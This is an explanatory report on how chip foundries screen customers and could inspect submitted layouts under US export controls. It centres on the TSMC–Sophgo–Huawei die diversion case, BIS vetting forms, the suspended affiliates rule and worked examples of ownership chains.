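# Foundry customer screening and inspection of submitted chip layouts

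## What a foundry receives and what it could check

A semiconductor foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Many firms that sell advanced processors, including Nvidia, own no chip factory. They send a finished design to a foundry such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest, and receive the chips some months later. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so foundries are an obvious place for a government to intervene if it wants to restrict who can get certain chips. A foundry can turn away a customer or a design before any chips are made, so nobody has to trace the chips afterwards.

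To refuse the right orders, a foundry has to find out who is behind each order (customer screening) and examine the design file to see what the design does (layout inspection). US export rules already require foundries to do a good deal of screening, but inspecting commercial layouts to determine their purpose is still largely hypothetical.

A foundry that checks badly could miss two kinds of chip. The first is an AI accelerator that its designer has passed off as a more ordinary chip or whose speed the designer has understated. SIA (2025), the US semiconductor trade association, uses "AI accelerators" for the high-performance chips that serve advanced AI applications. The second is a chip without a governance block, a circuit that a law or an international agreement would require on that type of chip. Governance blocks are meant to let an outside authority limit how people use a chip, learn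 where it is or receive reports on its use. They would be built into the silicon, which would make them harder for an owner to remove than software.

### From design code to packaged chip

An imaginary processor multiplies matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time. It has 200,000 copies of its basic circuit, the multiply-accumulate unit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total.

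The designer's engineers first write the chip as code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. A competent reader can tell from this code what the chip is for, because a multiply-accumulate operation takes about one line and the surrounding modules have names and comments. The designer guards the code closely, and the foundry usually doesn't see it.

Synthesis software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Each entry gives a gate's type (for example, one that switches on only when both its inputs are on) and the wires attached to it. The one line of multiplication becomes several hundred gates, even for 8-bit numbers, and no entry identifies them as a multiplier, though some names from the code may remain if the designer leaves them in. The netlist usually stays with the designer too, but a company without its own layout team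 may pass it to a design-service firm. That firm finishes the chip and sometimes orders it in its own name, so the foundry's customer may not be the chip's owner.

The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are small circuits whose shapes have already been drawn for a particular manufacturing process. Foundries supply or approve these libraries and give designers a process design kit, which contains the rules and electrical models of the process. They do this under a confidentiality agreement, often many months before the final design arrives, so they have plenty of time to check who the customer is.

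Next, placement and routing software gives every cell a position and draws the wires. The result is the layout, a collection of polygons, each with coordinates and a layer number, stored in the GDSII format or its more compact successor, OASIS. Where a shape repeats, the file defines it once as a named cell and lists where the copies go. Text labels may mark some connections. The file for a large chip can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and it need not describe the circuit's function.

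Handing this file to the foundry is called tape-out. The foundry then has a complete or nearly complete drawing of the chip, a far better starting point than most outside investigators get. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on hardware reverse engineering, describe five stages in recovering a netlist from a physical chip. Analysts strip off the package and remove the layers one by one, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, join the images, identify the wires and transistors in them, and extract the circuit. Nearly all of that labor goes into recovering shapes that the foundry already has in the file.

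The foundry, or a specialist mask shop, turns each layer of the layout into one or more masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use to project the design onto silicon. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and a set costs millions of dollars. The foundry normally keeps them. An inspection completed before mask-making covers every copy of the chip that those masks produce. However, designers often submit revisions, and some change only the metal wiring above the transistors, which is cheaper because the foundry can reuse the other masks. Rewiring can still change what the circuit does, so a revision needs to be checked even if the old layout was approved.

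Once the masks are ready, the foundry spends roughly three months building the circuit on silicon wafers 300 millimeters across. If the imaginary processor measures 800 square millimeters, close to the largest area that lithography machines can expose at once, about sixty copies fit on each wafer. After electrical tests, a saw or laser cuts the wafer into individual dies.

A bare die is fragile and can't practically be connected to a circuit board, so it goes into a package. For an AI accelerator, the package usually also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Some foundries package dies themselves. Otherwise the dies go to an outsourced assembly and test contractor (OSAT), and the foundry may not know what they become. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, raised this problem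 in its January 2025 foundry rule. BIS (2025) warned that a customer could order a chip with a transistor count just under the level that triggers suspicion, then hire an OSAT to build it into a packaged product that exceeds the legal limits.

### The checks foundries already run

Designers and foundries run automated checks on every design before tape-out is final, because a bad layout wastes a set of masks and months of factory time.

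The basic test is the design-rule check. Software compares the layout's polygons with the geometric rules of the process, such as how narrow a wire may be, how close two wires may run, and how far a patch of metal must overlap the connection beneath it. There are thousands of these rules at advanced process nodes (a node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "5 nanometer"). Manufacturability checks simulate how the light will print each pattern and flag those likely to come out broken or fused. They also look for areas with too little or too much metal, where polishing would leave the surface uneven.

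These checks don't show what a chip is for. Two wires that run too close together fail whether they carry part of a matrix product or a phone's volume setting, and a forbidden chip passes if its layout is drawn without errors.

Layout-versus-schematic checking comes closer to the circuit's function. The software works out from the polygons which transistors exist and how the wires join them, then compares the result with the designer's netlist. The designer, who has the netlist, normally runs this check. It establishes only that the layout matches the circuit the designer intended, so a concealed accelerator passes this check too. The first step, extracting the circuit, needs only the layout and the foundry's own description of its process, and regulators already rely on foundries being able to do something similar. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing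 Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February correction to the foundry rule, allows a foundry to settle borderline cases by running standard verification tools on the GDS file to estimate the number of transistors.

Although the foundry has the file and much of the software, BIS gave two reasons in the foundry rule to doubt that it could check whether a design is an accelerator. Contracts could prohibit a foundry from analyzing a customer's confidential design file, and performance is hard to judge from such a file. A government could override the contracts, but this would somewhat reduce customers' trust in foundries, and the technical difficulty would remain. BIS instead based its rule on facts that companies in the supply chain can verify. The foundry immediately knows the process node, and it can establish the transistor count with the OSAT. The rule then presumes that an advanced logic chip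 is a controlled data-center chip unless the foundry or OSAT can show otherwise.

### Blocks that the designer never sees in full

Almost no company lays out an entire large chip itself. Designers license ready-made blocks from other firms, such as memory arrays, processor cores or the interface circuits that connect a chip to its HBM. Some vendors deliver these blocks as code, which the designer synthesizes with the rest of the chip. Others sell finished layouts, hand-tuned for one foundry's process, and prefer not to show them to anyone who might copy them.

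In the second case the vendor often gives the designer only an abstract of the block, containing its outline, the positions of its connections, and models of its timing and behavior. This is enough to place and wire the block. The designer then tapes out a layout with an empty frame where the block belongs. The foundry, which has the full version from the vendor or drew the block itself, merges in the missing polygons before it makes the masks.

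The designer's own file may be missing some vendors' blocks, and the foundry's merged file may be the only complete drawing of the chip. An inspector who asked the designer for the layout could therefore be unable to see part of the circuit, even if the designer answered honestly. Permission to inspect the merged file is also harder to obtain, because the designer cannot consent on behalf of the vendors whose secrets it contains. The foundry does know which blocks it has merged, and an HBM interface is a strong hint about the finished product.

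### How export rules measure a chip

US rules define a controlled AI chip mainly by two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing speed:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The 2 in the TPP formula follows the industry habit of counting a multiplication and the addition after it as separate operations. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. Including it offsets the speed a chip gains by using shorter numbers. For example, 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 8 bits and 150 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. The speed is the theoretical peak, added up over all the processing units on the chip. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The formula ignores any speed gained by skipping zeros in the data.

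Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimeters. The area includes every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use at advanced nodes. Without a density test, a designer could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each under the TPP limit.

The thresholds stand in entry 3A090 of the US control list, as BIS set it out in February 2025:

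| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Neither paragraph covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended the foundry rule in November 2026, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no change to these numbers among the main changes.

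Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's figure already counts multiplication and addition separately, so the TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Dividing this by the die area of 826 square millimeters gives a performance density of about 6.0. The A100 falls just inside 3A090.a on both tests, and current accelerators have several times its TPP.

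The imaginary processor shows what an inspector would need to know to apply these definitions. If each of its 200,000 units completes one 8-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, then at 1.5 billion cycles per second the chip performs 300 trillion of these operations per second. Its TPP is 4,800, which puts it in 3A090.a. At 1 billion cycles per second, the TPP is 3,200. With an area of 800 square millimeters, the chip then has a density of 4, which puts it in 3A090.b if its maker sells it for data centers and outside 3A090 otherwise. If the same circuit fit in 500 square millimeters, the density would be 6.4, and a data-center chip would be back in 3A090.a.

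An inspector could in principle count the units in the layout, and the foundry can measure the area. The layout does not specify the clock speed. Engineers can estimate how fast a circuit could run from its signal paths, but its actual speed is partly a setting, which the customer may change after delivery. The layout also does not show whether the maker is targeting data centers. For the peak rate, BIS uses the highest figure the manufacturer claims in material such as a brochure.

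The foundry therefore relies on a number reported by the chip's designer, the company that gains most if the number is low. BIS wrote in January 2025 that the risk of designers misstating a chip's classification and diverting it "is not hypothetical". A few months earlier, dies made by TSMC had turned up in Huawei processors, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

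## How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, was once an ordinary TSMC customer. TSMC manufactured the Ascend 910, an AI processor that Huawei designed. In May and August 2020, the US government extended its license requirements for Huawei to cover chips that foreign foundries make with American technology. TSMC said in its annual report for 2022 that it had stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September 2020.

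Huawei went on selling AI processors. TSMC had made the main die for at least some units of the next model, the Ascend 910B, on another company's orders, though news reports credited the model to SMIC, a Chinese foundry with its own 7-nanometer process. Checks at TSMC could therefore have affected Huawei's supply.

### From Sophgo's orders to the second teardown

That company was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. In an August 2026 letter to the head of BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, wrote that TSMC produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo and that Huawei obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He called Sophgo a front company that ordered the dies as its own products and diverted them. TechSpot, relaying a Reuters story based on two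 unnamed people, reported that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC.

For this to work, TSMC had to be wrong about both who wanted the chip and what its specifications were. Since October 2022, US rules have also required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any company in China, so Sophgo could not lawfully have received such a die without one, even for its own servers. Moolenaar wrote that Chinese companies could at that time "simply lie" to a foundry about both the specifications and the end user. A foundry that caught either lie would have had grounds to stop the order.

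TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart and sells the analysis, dismantled at least one of Huawei's top AI accelerators in 2024 and found a 910B that TSMC had manufactured. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding on 22 October, citing people who knew about a report that was not public.

TSMC replied that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020 and had "proactively communicated" with the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* adds, citing Reuters, that TSMC told the government only after TechInsights had reported its finding. Both accounts can be true if TSMC contacted officials before they asked but after TechInsights had found the die. Tom's Hardware also reports that TSMC said earlier the same week that it had uncovered and refused an attempt by Huawei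 to order the 910B through a proxy. The article doesn't name the proxy, but if it was Sophgo, TSMC had already delivered many dies before it uncovered the plan.

TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo by late October, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it. The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese companies with AI chips made at 7 nanometers or below, according to ICT Business' *TSMC Struggles to Limit Access to Chips*.

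On 15 January 2025, the day the foundry rule came out, BIS added Sophgo and 15 others to the Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying the listed parties with controlled goods without a BIS license. In the announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), BIS accused Sophgo of advancing Beijing's plans for a domestic chip industry but did not mention Huawei. The public case that Sophgo acted as a front for Huawei therefore rests on unnamed sources, the House committee and the matching dies, and no court has ruled on it.

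In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C, a newer Huawei processor with two of the large dies in one package. It again found TSMC silicon. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported that October that TSMC had responded that this was the same die TechInsights had analyzed a year earlier, and that the company had since stopped making and selling it.

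### How a die leads back to an order

Tracing the 910B to Sophgo required both TechInsights' finding that TSMC had made the die and TSMC's knowledge of who had ordered each die it made. TechInsights could not tell who the customer was, and TSMC did not know which products its dies ended up in.

Neither company has published the comparison, but the general method is well established. The analyst opens the package, measures the die and looks for markings in the metal layers, such as a logo, a part number or a mask number. A designer can omit or fake these, so the analyst also cuts through the die and examines the cut edge under an electron microscope. The spacing of the transistors, the profile of their fins and the materials in the wires depend on the foundry's equipment and recipes, so a designer can't easily disguise them. These features differ measurably between TSMC's 7-nanometer process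 and SMIC's.

The foundry can then search its records. It made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, according to TSMC (2026), but the process and the exact width and height of the die should narrow that list to a few candidates. Engineers lay photographs of the die over each candidate's layout. If the memory arrays and the big repeated blocks are in the same places, they can zoom in and compare individual wires, which would not match between two separately designed chips of this size. The foundry can then trace the matching layout through its mask set to a customer's order.

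This is far easier than the netlist recovery that Karadağ and colleagues describe, because the analyst doesn't have to work out what the circuit does. But it requires a physical sample of the suspect product, and by the time the analyst has one, the dies have left the foundry.

A match shows that the die in the product and the die in the order share a design. Sophgo's denial could still be true in principle, since somebody else might have resold or stolen dies that Sophgo had ordered, but that is a poor explanation for millions of dies rather than a few wafers. A matching design also doesn't show when the foundry made a die. The 910C teardown alone is consistent with either a stockpile from before October 2024 or continued supply through another customer. TSMC's production records could settle the question, as could a serial number in the die, if the designer included one that records the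 wafer and lot.

### How many dies reached Huawei

The two estimates of the number of chips are "more than 2 million" and "nearly 3 million". Reuters published the higher one in April 2025, quoting an analyst whom Taiwan News identified as Lennart Heim of RAND, a US policy research institute. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) repeated it. This figure covers the chips that TSMC made to the design Sophgo ordered. The conclusion that they went to Huawei is an inference, though a strong one. The lower figure appears in PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion*, which doesn't name its source. None of this coverage explains how the chips were counted.

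The coverage also uses "chips" where it should use "dies". Each 910C contains two dies, so 3 million dies would make at most 1.5 million 910Cs.

The reported order value offers a rough test. Published descriptions of the 910B give its main die an area of about 665 square millimeters. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

N ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. With d = 300 and A = 665, the first term is 106, which is simply the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second term removes 26 for the incomplete dies around the edge. This leaves 80, or slightly fewer in practice because the outermost few millimeters of a wafer are unusable.

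Some of the 80 dies will not work. TSMC has not disclosed the yield, the share of good dies, for this design. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer has one randomly placed defect per 10 square centimeters, a plausible figure for a mature process, only about half of the dies this size will have none. Designers make many of the others usable by building in spare processor cores and switching off the broken ones. The yield could therefore be anywhere from about 50 to about 90 percent.

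TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices either. Outsiders often assume a 7-nanometer wafer costs about $10,000. The table shows how many working dies, in millions, $500 million would buy at that price, a lower one and a higher one.

| Price per wafer | Wafers | 50% yield | 75% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 62,500 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| $12,500 | 40,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

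At $10,000 a wafer, the published estimates of 2 million and 3 million dies correspond to yields of 50 and 75 percent, so the gap between them could come entirely from different assumptions about yield, not about Sophgo's orders. An estimate of 300,000 or 10 million dies would be hard to reconcile with the reported order value, but nothing here favors 3 million over 2 million.

The $500 million figure is also uncertain. The House committee took it from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and it is exactly half of the $1 billion penalty that Reuters had reported. Because the maximum penalty by law is twice the value of the transactions, one of these numbers may well have been calculated from the other.

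Estimating the number of dies from demand gives a total of similar size. Tom's Hardware cited sales of more than half a million 910B-class processors in 2024, and Notebookcheck reported a forecast of 653,000 910Cs. A 910B-class processor uses one die and a 910C uses two, so Huawei would need about 1.8 million dies. The number from TSMC could be lower if SMIC made some of them, or higher because Huawei would also have ruined some dies during packaging and kept others in stock.

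TSMC-made chips may also have reached Huawei through other channels. Moolenaar wrote that TSMC has cut ties with other companies over similar concerns, and neither estimate clearly includes them.

### What TSMC could have noticed

If Sophgo ordered 50,000 wafers over two years, its orders averaged 25,000 a year, or about 0.2 percent of the 12.9 million wafers TSMC shipped in 2024. The orders were still large for a customer of Sophgo's rank. TSMC's ten biggest customers supplied 76 percent of its 2024 revenue of roughly $90 billion, so the other five hundred or so spent an average of a little over $40 million each. If Sophgo spent $250 million a year, it spent about six times that average. TSMC's sales staff must have known that the account was important, and they could have asked who was buying so many large processors from a company with a modest presence in the server market.

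The die's size was also a clue, because very few products need 665 square millimeters of 7-nanometer silicon. Huawei's processor works with stacks of HBM beside it, so the layout would have contained HBM interfaces. TSMC had also manufactured the original Ascend 910. The 910B die is a different, larger design, but comparing the two layouts might have revealed shared circuitry. It is not publicly known whether anyone at TSMC tried this.

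Much of this had an innocent explanation, since Sophgo was an AI chip company and an order from it for a large AI die was not strange in itself. The harder question for TSMC was how such a die could legally be sent to China without a license. Under the thresholds that BIS adopted in October 2023, a data-center chip with this area stays outside entry 3A090 only if its TPP is below about 2,130. That is a performance density of 3.2, roughly half that of Nvidia's A100, which TSMC had been making at 7 nanometers since 2020. Sophgo would have had to present its die as remarkably slow for its size, or as a product for uses other than data centers, for which the limit is a TPP of 4,800. The second claim would be difficult to believe for an order of millions of units. Sophgo's actual declarations have never been made public, so it isn't possible to judge how plausible its explanation was.

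According to the House committee, TSMC exported unpackaged dies, and someone else assembled the Ascend processor. TSMC would therefore have seen the most distinctive part of an Ascend, but not the finished product. Tom's Hardware assumed that TSMC saw the whole system when it argued in October 2024 that Huawei could not possibly have got the Ascend 910 past TSMC through an intermediary, because the system is so complex, with a processor die, a separate input-output die and four stacks of HBM in one package.

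TSMC could not track the dies after Sophgo took delivery, and it had no access to whatever Sophgo and Huawei had agreed. It also could not determine the clock speed from the layout, so it could not calculate the TPP without relying on Sophgo.

TSMC made a general version of this argument in its annual report for 2024, which Taipei Times (2025) covered as a response to the affair. TSMC wrote that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses the final products and how. Its report for 2025 added that export controls often depend on performance characteristics that foundries "may not be able to verify independently". Both statements are fair as far as they go, but TSMC had the size of the die, the contents of the layout and the value of the account in its own records. Together, these should have been enough to prompt questions before the first large shipment, even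 if they would not have proved that Huawei was behind the order.

BIS had also given foundries a list of warning signs of a restricted design in its October 2023 rule, including a very high transistor count combined with HBM. TSMC's best defense is that some of Sophgo's orders may have come before that rule, and that BIS did not presume advanced chips to be restricted until the foundry rule of January 2025. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that under the amendments of November 2026, foundries can no longer assume that a customer's performance figures are correct.

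### The investigation and the possible fine

The Commerce Department has been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo since late 2024. In April 2025, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Japan Times (2025) that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. Its two sources were not authorized to speak publicly. Cao (2025) wrote in a summary of the Reuters report, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, that it was unclear how and when the case would end.

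A $1 billion fine is about the most the law would allow on $500 million of orders. BIS does sometimes demand the maximum. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for illegal shipments worth about $126 million, and described the fine as the statutory limit. Bosch, the German engineering company, sent Huawei about $72 million of sensors and car software without a license, but it reported itself and cooperated, and in June 2026 BIS settled for $36 million, half the value of the goods. The same ratio would give TSMC a fine of $250 million. TSMC also went to the authorities itself, but an AI processor is a more serious matter than a phone sensor, and if Reuters is right about the timing, TSMC came forward only after TechInsights had found the die.

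Some outlets have reported the fine as fact, including Notebookcheck, which wrote in October 2025 that TSMC "got fined $1 billion". This is almost certainly a misreading of the April story, because BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 puts the total of all civil and criminal penalties the agency imposed in calendar year 2025 at about $324 million.

Later documents also treat the case as open. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC said it had been cooperating with US and Taiwanese authorities since October 2024, and warned that regulators might yet find it in violation if a customer's product turned out to need a license. The only material legal proceeding it listed was a patent dispute. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China still called the $1 billion penalty "potential". By early December 2026 neither BIS nor TSMC had announced a settlement or a fine.

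## Establishing who the customer is

A foundry can withhold its process design kit until it knows who the customer is. No foundry publishes its full procedure for identifying customers. The ten checks below come from BIS's vetting form for chip designers, press reports of TSMC's guidance and ordinary commercial practice.

| Check | Document | Who can confirm it | Signs of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
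| Legal identity | Certificate of incorporation, extract from the company register | The registry | The company is a few months old, or someone has borrowed a real company's name |
| Place of operation | Lease, payroll and tax records | Landlord, tax office, a visitor to the site | The address belongs to a mailbox service |
| Ultimate parent | Ownership chart, consolidated accounts | Registries in each country, the auditor | The chain ends in a country with closed records |
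| Major shareholders | Share register, investment agreements | Investors, company lawyers | Stakes fall just under a legal threshold, or a shareholder has no visible means |
| Sanctions-list match | Names, addresses and registration numbers | Anyone, from public lists | The name is new but the address or manager is not |
| Design history and staff | Earlier products, résumés, patents | Former foundries, buyers of earlier products | Thirty employees submit a design that would take several hundred |
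| Source of funds | Audited accounts, bank records | Bank, auditor | The order exceeds the customer's revenue, or a stranger pays |
| Licenses for design software and circuit blocks | License agreements | The vendors | Another company holds the license |
| End user | Purchase orders, signed end-user statement | The named buyer | The buyer doesn't know the product or couldn't use so many |
| Packager and shipping route | Packaging contract, shipping papers, receipts for dies | The packager, carriers, customs | The wafers go to a freight company's warehouse |

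Some of these documents prove much more than others. A customer can forge its own copy of a register extract, so the foundry should order one directly from the registry. Even a genuine extract mostly repeats what the company filed, because few registries investigate. Ownership is harder to confirm. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, doesn't record shareholders, and in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down general public access to the registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. For many customers, the foundry has to establish ownership from papers the customer supplies and whatever a commercial data firm has collected.

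Checking the customer's name against sanctions lists is the easiest check. The US government combines its lists, including the Entity List, in a searchable Consolidated Screening List. A Chinese company's name can have several English versions, so a careful foundry also searches for the Chinese characters and the address. The search only finds companies the government already knows about.

License agreements probably deserve more attention than they get. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the software that engineers use to lay out advanced chips, and each knows who its paying customers are. The foundry also deals directly with the vendors whose finished blocks it merges into the layout. If the vendor of an HBM interface licensed it to a company other than the foundry's customer, the rest of the design probably came from that company too. The vendor has a reason to answer the foundry's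 questions, since it wants to be paid for each use. This check fails if the true designer drew all the blocks itself, or if the front company bought the licenses in its own name.

To confirm the end user, the foundry should contact the named buyer through details it has found independently, because a phone number on the customer's form may lead back to the customer.

### What BIS asks in its vetting form

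The foundry rule of January 2025 includes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions, seven of which concern the company's legitimacy. BIS asks, for example, whether the company lacks a website, whether its phone number has the wrong country code for its address, and whether a supposedly civilian company shares its address with a military facility. It also asks whether public records contradict what the company says about itself, as when a "large enterprise" has only a few employees on file.

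Three more questions deal with the screening lists, covering the company's name and address, and any overlap between its senior managers or technical leaders and those of a listed company. BIS then asks whether a parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner appears on the lists, and whether any of them, or any other party to the deal, is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

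The last eight questions are about the order. They include whether the quantity is too large for a company of that size, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination, whether the customer is overpaying, and whether money is coming from a third-country company that has no other part in the deal.

Every "yes" needs an explanation, and if that doesn't settle the matter, the foundry must investigate before going ahead. No explanation or document is required for a "no". The law firm WSGR wrote in February 2025 that the designer gives the form to the foundry, which relays it to BIS. Unless the foundry checks the answers, BIS therefore receives the customer's unverified description of itself.

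The form also leaves out several of the ten checks. BIS doesn't ask about software licenses, earlier designs or where the customer got its money. The ownership questions cover parents, subsidiaries and ultimate beneficial owners, so a customer could leave out a large minority shareholder without lying. BIS acknowledges that the questions are not exhaustive.

BIS requires the form only for "authorized" designers, which are companies in Taiwan or certain allied countries that BIS has not yet vetted itself. A designer that wants the more permanent "approved" status has to apply to BIS and submit more information. It must describe its ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips it expects to design and their intended uses, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS and the other agencies that review the application can compare these statements with intelligence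 that no foundry has.

### The suspended rule on affiliates

Until September 2025, a listed company could get around the Entity List by founding a new company abroad. BIS applied each listing to the company's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, which stayed unrestricted until BIS found and listed them individually.

BIS tried to end this with the affiliates rule, which it published in the Federal Register (2025) on 30 September. The rule automatically extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they hold 50 percent or more. The stakes of several listed companies count together, and so do stakes held through other companies that the rule covers. Exporters are liable even for honest mistakes. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but can't find out how much, has to resolve the question, apply for a license or find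 an exception that applies. Smaller stakes don't trigger the restrictions, but a significant one is a warning sign that calls for further checks, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025).

A name search would no longer have been enough, because the Consolidated Screening List doesn't include these affiliates. BIS accepted that the extra work would take exporters time, but pointed out that many already did it to comply with the Treasury Department's financial sanctions, which have long used a 50 percent threshold.

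The rule was in force for about six weeks. In another Federal Register notice (2025), BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two countries, which suggests that the rule's return depends more on trade negotiations than on how well the rule would work.

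The suspension matters less for AI chips than for others. A foundry still needs a license to supply a controlled AI chip to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. For ordinary chips, a foundry may currently supply a listed company's unlisted subsidiary for the subsidiary's own use, but not if the foundry knows that the chips will go on to the parent.

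### A customer that passes a name search

Larch, an imaginary chip designer in the Netherlands, wants to order an advanced processor. Its ownership looks like this:

| Company | Location | Owners | On the Entity List? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | Netherlands | Birch, 100% | No |
| Birch | Luxembourg | Alder, 60%; Larch's founders, 40% | No |
| Alder | Hong Kong | Company X, 35%; Company Y, 15%; various small investors, 50% | No |
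| X and Y | Mainland China | Public shareholders | Yes |

A search for Larch's name, address and directors finds nothing, so a foundry that checks only those will accept the order. A check of Larch's parent companies shows that Birch owns Larch and Alder controls Birch, so Larch has a parent in Hong Kong. The foundry therefore needs a license to supply Larch with a controlled AI chip, even while the affiliates rule is suspended.

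If BIS brings the rule back, the restrictions will cover Larch's other orders too. X and Y together own 50 percent of Alder, with the same 35 and 15 percent stakes as in BIS's Federal Register example, so Alder would be restricted. Birch and Larch would be restricted as well, because Alder owns at least half of Birch and Birch owns all of Larch.

The calculation takes each ownership link separately. Multiplying the stakes instead would put X and Y's economic interest in Larch at only 30 percent (0.50 × 0.60 × 1.00). Because the threshold is fixed, a listed company can work out how much it has to sell to take its affiliates out of the rule. Alder, Birch and Larch would all drop out if X sold one percentage point of Alder, even though X and Y's interest in Larch would only fall to 29.4 percent.

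Larch could also get past the parent check. Suppose the founders increase their stake in Birch to 60 percent and Alder keeps 40. On paper, Larch no longer has a Chinese parent. The foundry would have to look at major shareholders to find Alder. If the founders bought their extra shares with a loan from Alder, the foundry would also have to ask where the money came from to understand who might really be in charge. If Alder put its shares in a Luxembourg lawyer's name, the share register wouldn't show Alder.

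### What TSMC added in November 2026

Chinese chip designers have had more reason to hide their location or ownership since 19 November 2026, when BIS's amendments to the foundry rule took effect. Until then, TSMC could accept some advanced orders from Chinese designers after checking that the chip's performance was below the legal limits, so a dishonest designer might have lied about the chip instead. TSMC can no longer accept most of these customers' orders on that basis. Morrison Foerster notes that the routes BIS has narrowed depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

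BIS seems to have expected this. It also cut back a fast track for orders handled by approved packagers. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. In the same package, BIS tightened controls on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. To comply with those controls, foreign foundries must check their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from China and the other countries in the group. BIS mentions no minimum stake in its summary.

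Two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC's own guidance now requires closer scrutiny of where customers operate, their parent companies and major shareholders, their packagers and their shipping routes (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). The checks also cover orders through overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. TSMC told Reuters only that it would comply with the new rules.

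The guidance names major shareholders and packagers, which BIS's form omits. It also covers customers in places that BIS generally considers low-risk, such as Larch in the Netherlands. The definition of a major shareholder is not public. If the threshold were 25 percent, TSMC would have to look into Alder's 40 percent stake, but four friendly investors with 10 percent each could hold the same shares unnoticed.

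Intermediaries are a particular problem because many are legitimate. A design-service firm may order wafers for a dozen clients, and its own paperwork will be valid. The foundry has to repeat the checks for each of these clients, who may never have dealt with it and may not want the firm to name them.

The Financial Times reported that foundry operators TSMC and Samsung suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the rule took effect. They did so because the law had changed, and there is no sign that they had caught these customers lying. Foundries rarely announce that they have dropped a customer over a false identity, so the number of such cases is unknown.

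### Why a real company is harder to catch

Most of BIS's questions about legitimacy are good at exposing shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. A shell may have no engineers or earlier products, and its address may belong to an office that serves hundreds of other companies. Its founders can fake some signs of a real business, but a convincing history takes years to build. A site visit and a few calls to supposed customers should expose most shells.

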